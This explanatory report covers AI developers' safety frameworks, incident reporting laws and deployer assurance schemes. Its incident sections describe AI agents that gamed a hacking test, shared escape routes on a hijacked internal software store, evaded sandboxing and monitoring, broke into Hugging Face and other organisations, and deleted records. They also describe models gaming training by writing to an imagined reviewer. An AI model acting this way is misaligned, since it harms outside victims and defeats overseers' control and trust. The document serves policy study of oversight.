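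OpenAI does not describe its current documents as full safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The company acknowledges that it will be difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

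Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which must cover the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. GovAI welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. The evidence may also become less trustworthy as models improve. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

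### When the safeguards are not ready

OpenAI's framework ties particular safeguards to each threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of the three tracked categories requires stronger security controls. If the category is biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. A model that reaches High only in the third category, speeding up AI research, requires just the security controls.

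OpenAI cannot release a High model if its safeguards are inadequate. Under the stricter rule for Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, then continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and announced four days later that Astra had reached Critical. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework lets OpenAI decide that. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning the update in August 2026.

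The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Version 3.4 of its policy commits it to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay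 until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies in the more likely situation, where some competitors are careful and others are not. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

### Who makes the decision

Executives make the final decision at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the boards have different roles.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
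|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Internal experts draft the Risk Report. | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. |
| Who advises | Staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders as well. | The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. |
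| Who can overrule | The policy describes no general power to reverse a decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports. | The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. |
| What the board sees | The decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback, after approval. | Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports. |

Anthropic needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board, when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. An extra check is sensible here because a company can easily accept the argument that its competitors are doing the same thing anyway. OpenAI's exception for competition has no equivalent step, although its board could still intervene. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI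 (2025) confirmed that the board's committee can delay a major release until it has resolved its safety concerns.

Under version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, a model that reaches one of the framework's thresholds can go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The company names several internal councils as examples of such bodies.

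### Models used only inside the company

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. Outside users can't misuse the model during that time, but employees can, and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

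Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. If the model is still in internal use, Anthropic's next Risk Report must also cover it. The 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes that determination, and it doesn't have to publish anything before staff start using the model. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by both people and models.

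OpenAI's safeguards begin before a model is released. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and external release. Since August, OpenAI's expanded monitoring has covered all use of Astra with tools, both during training and outside it.

### How employees can object

Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a possible violation anonymously. They can choose who receives it, and the options include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk, but it only "may"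 tell the public. In early 2026, Anthropic also introduced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with most other staff, which gives them information they need to report problems. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise a company) to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

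Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some legal protection, including a ban on retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

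### Can executives ignore their safety advisers?

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses the chair and can reject the group's advice. Leadership can also decide without the group's involvement. Critics can reasonably object that the people with the most to gain from a launch choose their own advisers, and that an adviser who objects too often may not be reappointed.

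OpenAI's stated reason is that the group should not be able to "filibuster", or block a decision by holding up its advice. Other arguments for giving executives the final decision are that they control the money and staff that safeguards require, that they can act quickly in an emergency, and that it is clear whom to blame if they get it wrong. Anthropic's policy suggests another argument, because the company believes the world could become less safe if careful developers stop while others continue, and weighing that possibility takes more than technical knowledge of safeguards.

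These are decent reasons for not giving advisers a veto, but they don't justify keeping the public from knowing when executives overrule the advisers. OpenAI keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and it commits to publishing its own reasons for deploying a model, but not to revealing whether the group disagreed. Anthropic doesn't commit to revealing internal disagreement either, though it sends the internal feedback to its board and the trust.

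The advice also depends on the staff who prepare it. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report and later added OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff handle the risks by subject, so the dispute is largely about whether a central team remains.

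A central team would be useful because the risks interact. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, making every other risk harder to track.

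## What must a company do when something goes wrong?

A serious incident is an event involving AI that causes or nearly causes grave harm, and that a company must handle or report under its own policy or the law. Several happened in 2026, when models taking hacking tests broke into the computers of real organisations. The safeguards in a safety policy are meant to prevent such events, and incident response is what the company does when those safeguards fail.

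### The steps of incident response

The steps are much the same as in ordinary computer security. The right-hand column gives plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August and September 2026.

| Step | What the company does | What OpenAI and Anthropic plan or have done |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | It notices the problem through monitoring, its staff or outsiders. | OpenAI requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Anthropic has a detector for attempts to escape a test environment. |
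| Classify | It decides how serious the problem is and who needs to know. | OpenAI is writing a severity scale, with a response for each level. |
| Contain | It restricts the model, rolls it back to an earlier version or withdraws it. | OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't quickly dismiss a severe alert. Anthropic's detector blocks the action and ends the task. |
| Notify | It tells the people affected and the authorities. | OpenAI will specify who decides on telling affected parties, "where appropriate". |
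| Find the cause | It works out why the model acted as it did and why the safeguards failed. | Both companies arranged outside investigations of their 2026 incidents. |
| Correct | It fixes the fault and decides when work can restart. | OpenAI will specify who can approve a restart. |
| Disclose | It tells the public what happened. | Anthropic is setting up a regular process, with criteria for what it reports and when. |

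These plans came after the incidents, and they are mostly separate from the companies' safety frameworks, which deal mainly with decisions before release. METR's list of nine common elements in those frameworks has no entry for incident response. The closest entry covers conditions for halting deployment, which can include withdrawing a model. Anthropic's policy sets out what happens after a confirmed violation, but a model can break into someone's computers even when the company has followed its policy exactly.

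Notification is the weakest step. OpenAI's plan sets time limits for alerting its own staff and pausing the work, but not for telling a victim.

A company can also use these steps before anyone outside the company is harmed. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, for example by writing notes to an imagined reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

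### Who has to be told, and how quickly

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law lets each company decide how to respond but sets a deadline for reporting incidents. New York and the European Union also set reporting deadlines.

| | California, SB 53 (enacted September 2025) | New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025, with agreed amendments) | EU Code of Practice (July 2025) |
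|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same events as in California | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
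| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
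| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets reporting deadlines in days, and also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Legislators can change any of these deadlines, as New York did before its law took effect, so it is worth checking the current text.

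The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, may not have been reportable in California. Nobody died or was injured, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack could still fall under the law's deception category. OpenAI's models certainly got round the company's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether the models deceived the company and whether a hacking test was "designed" to produce this behaviour.

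The EU code fits better, since it explicitly covers cyberattacks. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was also involved.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI gave them to the internal prototype and to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, to find the limits of what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Many of the agents (copies of a model working on their own) looked for ways to cheat. They turned an internal software store into a message board, where they shared discoveries and ways to reach the internet. They then searched Hugging Face for answers,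 and between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of its systems and copied private code.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Its technical report gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue.
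- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, staff found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand given that a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking, so staff had to judge whether these signs were part of the exercise. But the agents were moving around OpenAI's own research network, which should have made it clear that the signs were not part of it. Information also failed to reach the right people. Another team had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance.

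Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the break-in had ended.

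OpenAI concluded that the models had been misaligned and that its safeguards had been too narrow. During training, which sometimes rewarded cheating, agents had become more inclined to cheat. The company had a system that monitored models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company had stopped all use of the prototype by 25 July and later introduced the stronger isolation and wider monitoring described in the previous section.

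In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its newest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

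### The staff warnings

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them on 29 September, in a story that The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

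In a Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said it was improving its practices, recognised that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development.

The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. But their main worry was well founded, since OpenAI later acknowledged the gap in monitoring. It is harder to say whether acting on the emails would have prevented it, because that depends on which tests the company would have started to monitor, and how soon.

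Outside researchers had trouble getting OpenAI's attention too. After the security firm Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems in July, OpenAI's head of information security called the lengths the firm had gone to "pathetic", according to the Chinese account's version of the message. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September, a researcher at another group said that OpenAI didn't process its report of a serious flaw until he contacted people he knew at the company. A company that relies on its own detection needs to handle such reports quickly.

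### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

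In each case, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, from which 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third broke into a company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

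Anthropic found a fourth incident after it started gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. Its first search had missed a set of test runs, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. By the time it disclosed this on 9 September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped its attack. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers re-ran the newest model from points during its attack, it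 usually kept going, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also reported in September that one model had deleted a victim's records, which its July account does not mention.

In response, Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused some of the riskier training for several weeks. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor every run as it happens, among other practices. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet.

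On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case that Anthropic had not found itself. It said Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Meta and Google

Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions by their AI models. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). According to 凤凰网, the companies did not know about the attacks as they happened, as with Anthropic's incidents.

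### Can a company find and judge its own incidents?

The dates for OpenAI and Anthropic show where most of the delay occurred.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | From April | January |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its models | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic was gathering records for METR |
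| Company identified it | 20 July | 24 July | After finding the missed records in August |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |

OpenAI linked the break-in to its models nine days after the break-in began and told the public a day later. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents, then six days to publish. Both disclosed fairly quickly once they knew. But the legal deadlines also start only when the company knows, so they limit a delay that was already short. They don't limit how long a company takes to find an incident, and a company that never searches its records has nothing to report.

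Searching for incidents isn't necessarily difficult. Anthropic found three in its own records in about a day, after a competitor's announcement prompted it to look. The fourth came to light because an outside investigator was about to see the evidence. Victims are less reliable at discovering incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but at least two of Anthropic's victims did not.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a little unfair to Hugging Face, which announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part, but it describes Anthropic's first three cases well, since the company could probably have kept them secret. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, though outsiders can't know how many companies did not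 disclose theirs.

Classification is harder to fix than detection, because it involves judgement even when everyone is honest. Anthropic published its first explanation quickly, and later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. Publishing quickly was probably right, since the victims needed to know. But the first explanation reflected better on its models than the later one, and the company reached it alone. If a law makes reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer, a regulator may be relying on that kind of early judgement.

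Better monitoring will help, but monitors can make the same mistake. In Anthropic's tests, new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

Regulators could ask companies to report more near misses. Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. A wider rule could reasonably cover the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI had evidence that agents were misusing its network, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The length of the deadline would also matter. Counted from that alert, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of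 the break-in, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 30 June.

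## How do companies that use AI, but do not build it, apply the same steps?

A shop, bank or hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain the model and may know little about how the supplier tested it. But it decides where to use the system, what data to give it and how closely staff check the results, and its safety policy is mostly about those decisions. The harms are usually much smaller than an engineered pandemic and much more frequent, so the organization can often count mistakes instead of asking experts to guess how likely they are.

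### From a pledge to a working policy

To turn a general pledge such as "We use AI responsibly" into an operational policy, a company has to tie it to particular systems and people. One free guide is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST released version 1.0 in 2023 and is revising it.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", a company sets its rules and decides who is responsible. Under "map", it works out where it uses AI and whom that could affect. Under "measure", it tests and monitors the systems. Under "manage", it decides how to respond to the risks, which can include switching a system off. The four functions contain 72 outcomes, several of which match practical steps a deployer needs to take.

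| Step | What the deployer does | Related NIST outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | It lists every AI system in use and what each one is for. | Govern 1.6 |
| Impact assessment | It works out who could be harmed, how likely that is and how badly. | Map 1.1, Map 5.1 |
| Named owner | It makes one person answerable for each system. | Govern 2.1, Govern 2.3 |
| Controls | It reduces the risk and records what remains. | Manage 1.3, Manage 1.4 |
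| Monitoring | It keeps checking the system after launch. | Measure 2.4 |
| Incident plan | It decides in advance who can switch the system off and whom to tell. | Manage 2.4, Manage 4.3 |
| Supplier terms | It sets conditions for suppliers and plans for their failures. | Govern 6.1, Govern 6.2 |

NIST lets each organisation choose which of the framework's 72 outcomes to apply, and doesn't intend them as a checklist. That is sensible, because the framework has to suit both a small charity and a large bank. But a company can say it "uses the NIST framework" after adopting only a handful of the outcomes, so a customer should ask which ones.

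The inventory comes first because a company can't assess a system it doesn't know it has. Purchasing records won't show chatbots that employees use through their own accounts, or AI features that a supplier has added to existing software.

An impact assessment can be a few lines long for a tool that corrects spelling, but it needs to be much longer for one that ranks job applicants. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and the views of outsiders, and comparing the system with alternatives that don't use AI. The company should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. NIST also says regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. For a company that didn't build the system, a reasonable equivalent is to involve someone other than the manager who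 wants to buy it.

NIST asks companies to document roles and executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Naming one owner for each system is a little stricter, and it helps in an emergency, when staff need to know who can turn the system off.

The contract with the supplier matters because the supplier might replace the underlying model overnight, and the deployer's test results would then apply to a product it no longer uses. A good contract requires notice of such changes and of incidents, gives the deployer access to logs, and limits what the supplier can do with the deployer's data. Before signing, the deployer can follow CPA.com's *AI solution due diligence guide for accounting firms* (2025), which recommends asking for an independent report on the supplier's controls and a list of the subcontractors that process data. It also recommends a trial with the firm's own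 or anonymised data to test how accurate the product is and how often it makes things up.

### An invented risk-register entry

A risk register is a list of a company's known risks, with an owner and a plan for each. All the figures in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | An assistant answers questions on a retailer's website, including questions about refunds. |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
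| Hazard | The assistant gives wrong refund advice. |
| Frequency | 200,000 conversations a month × 0.5% = 1,000 cases |
| Control | Staff review refund advice and correct 80% of the mistakes before they cost anything. |
| Residual risk | 200 cases × $40 = $8,000 a month |
| Risk tolerance | $20,000 a month |
| Monitoring | Each week, staff outside the review team check a random sample of 2,000 conversations. |
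| Shutdown trigger | The weekly sample contains 18 or more cases of wrong refund advice, or the assistant reveals one customer's data to another. |

The residual cost is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, where *N* is the number of conversations, *e* the error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *L* the loss from each remaining error. The owner can use this formula to choose which control to change. For example, if extra reviewers cost $5,000 a month and raised the share of errors caught from 80% to 90%, the remaining errors would fall from 200 to 100. That would save $4,000, which is less than the reviewers cost.

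Alternatively, the retailer could have the assistant display approved refund text instead of writing its own answers. Suppose this costs $3,000 a month and cuts the error rate to 0.1%. The assistant then makes 200 mistakes, reviewers miss 40, and the residual cost falls to $1,600, a saving of $6,400. The remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, but even if reviewers caught only 60% of them, the saving would be $4,800. The retailer should therefore switch to approved text before hiring more reviewers.

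The weakest figure in the entry is the 80% catch rate, because reviewers know they caught 800 mistakes but not how many they missed. If they catch only half, the assistant made 1,600 mistakes and 800 got through, which puts the residual cost at $32,000, well over the tolerance. The review team's records would look the same in either case, so someone outside the team has to check a random sample, recording both the assistant's mistakes and whether the reviewers corrected them.

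The company bases the shutdown trigger on its tolerance of $20,000 a month, which allows 500 uncorrected errors at $40 each. If reviewers do catch 80% of errors, that limit equals 2,500 errors before review, or 1.25% of conversations. A weekly sample of 2,000 conversations should contain about 10 errors at the normal rate and about 25 at the limit. Because samples vary by chance, a trigger of 25 errors would miss roughly half the weeks at the limit. A trigger of 18 would catch about 94% of those weeks and cause a false alarm about once in 70 normal weeks.

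When the trigger is reached, the owner turns off refund answers and sends those customers to staff. The retailer needs enough staff to handle them, or the owner will be reluctant to act. The entry should list who can approve a restart. The retailer should also retest when the supplier's model changes to a new version, even if the weekly samples look normal.

The $40 covers only the retailer's loss. If the assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer might give up, and the mistake would cost the retailer nothing. NIST's framework covers effects on individuals and society as well as on the organisation, so a proper assessment would also count the customer's loss. Sometimes the company has to pay for that loss. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare.

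### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

NIST offers no certificate for following its framework. A company that wants one can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 as *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system*. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, says the standard is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for a "management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. The requirements include risk and impact assessments, monitoring and continual improvement. A company can combine the standard with other ISO management systems, such as the one for information security.

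ISO writes standards but doesn't certify companies. Separate certification bodies do that, broadly in this order:

1. Accreditation. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. The British certifier BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.
2. Scope. The company decides which parts of its business and which AI activities the management system covers. The certificate applies only to those.
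3. Document review. Auditors read the policies, risk assessments and other records to see whether the system is ready for a full audit.
4. On-site audit. Auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company has to deal with any serious failures before it gets a certificate.
5. Surveillance visits. Auditors return at least once a year to check part of the system, and carry out a full recertification audit every three years.

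The general rules for this process come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements specific to AI, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). Accreditation for AI is also recent. ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first in September 2024, according to the American auditor Sensiba, and the German certifier DQS says the accreditation arrangements are still being developed. A buyer should therefore check that the certifier is accredited for this particular standard.

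A certificate is good evidence that a company has a management system and follows it within the stated scope. At the retailer, auditors could confirm that the assistant has an owner, that staff checked the weekly samples, and that someone turned off refund answers when a sample contained 18 errors. They might ask how the retailer chose its $20,000 tolerance, but they wouldn't run thousands of test conversations to measure the error rate themselves.

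The certificate therefore doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. It is mostly evidence that the company met the certificate's requirements, which may not be adequate. A supplier's certificate also doesn't cover how a customer uses the product.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. According to Mondaq, a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report covers whether they operated effectively. Type 2 is more useful to a customer because it covers a period of months.

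A SOC 2 report can show that a supplier restricts access to customer data, but it isn't designed to show whether an AI agent will invent a refund policy. It also doesn't cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also insures AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a set of more than 50 controls aimed at risks like these.

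In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI | A service company's controls, mainly over data and systems | One or more chosen AI agents and the controls around them |
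| Main evidence | Documents, interviews and records | Documents and records, with tests of the controls | Simulated attacks and other technical tests, plus documents and records |
| Who does the work | A certification body | An accounting firm | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the other evidence |
| Who oversees the examiner | National accreditation bodies | AICPA, through its standards and peer reviews | AIUC |
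| Frequency | Full audit every three years, with visits at least once a year | Usually once a year | Annual audit, with technical retests every quarter |

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the AIUC-1 process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited. The company being assessed first chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC looks for gaps in the controls and helps the company fix them. It then tests the agent for problems such as data leaks, invented answers and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

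The technical tests are the main advantage of the pairing because they cover the agent's behavior as well as the paperwork. Quarterly retests also suit products that change often. But "comprehensive" overstates the coverage. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent to certify. He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

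The US business of the accounting firm KPMG announced in August that it held both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and AIUC-1 certification (KPMG, 2026). The AIUC-1 certification covers only one platform, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. The results are useful to buyers of aIQ Capture but provide little information about the firm's other AI systems.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing promising but warns that customers can mistake a report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Her warning is more persuasive because her firm sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from its success. Conflicts of interest are a separate concern because AIUC writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

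SOC 2 also has problems. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, told the Journal of Accountancy in May 2026 that some firms relied too heavily on outside software platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. AICPA has also proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

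If the retailer's supplier held a SOC 2 report and AIUC-1 certification, the retailer would have decent evidence about data security and how the assistant responds to common attacks. The retailer would still have to test the assistant on its refund policy, which the supplier's auditors had probably never seen.

### How many companies do this?

The broadest recent evidence is *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The foundation is the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and compliance products. The study covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

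According to the summary of the results in the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, about 44% of the companies reported having an AI strategy, but only one in ten had publicly committed to following an AI governance framework. A strategy isn't necessarily a safety policy, since it might be entirely about cutting costs. Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* adds that 71% include ethical principles. If that means 71% of the strategies, which seems the most likely reading, about 31% of all the companies have a strategy that includes ethical principles.

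Fewer companies have specific practices than have strategies. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies conduct no AI impact assessments, and fewer than one in ten assess ethical or human rights effects. 14% have policies to limit harm to workers from AI, and 31% offer training or reskilling for a workplace using AI.

The 72% is probably too high. A company can assess its systems without publishing anything about it, and a study based largely on public disclosures would count that company as doing nothing. But companies have reason to describe their own practices favorably, and a company that assessed one chatbot might count the same as one that assessed every system it uses.

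None of these figures measures how many companies have working controls. An impact assessment is only a step towards a working control. If the invented retailer answered a survey about its refund assistant, the results would show that it had a review process, but someone would have to check the assistant's conversations to learn whether that process caught 80% of the mistakes or half of them.

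## How firm are the promises as written?

Counting safety practices is a poor way to judge frontier developers too. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks counts a firm promise to stop the same as a heavily hedged one. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to do.

### SaferAI's scores

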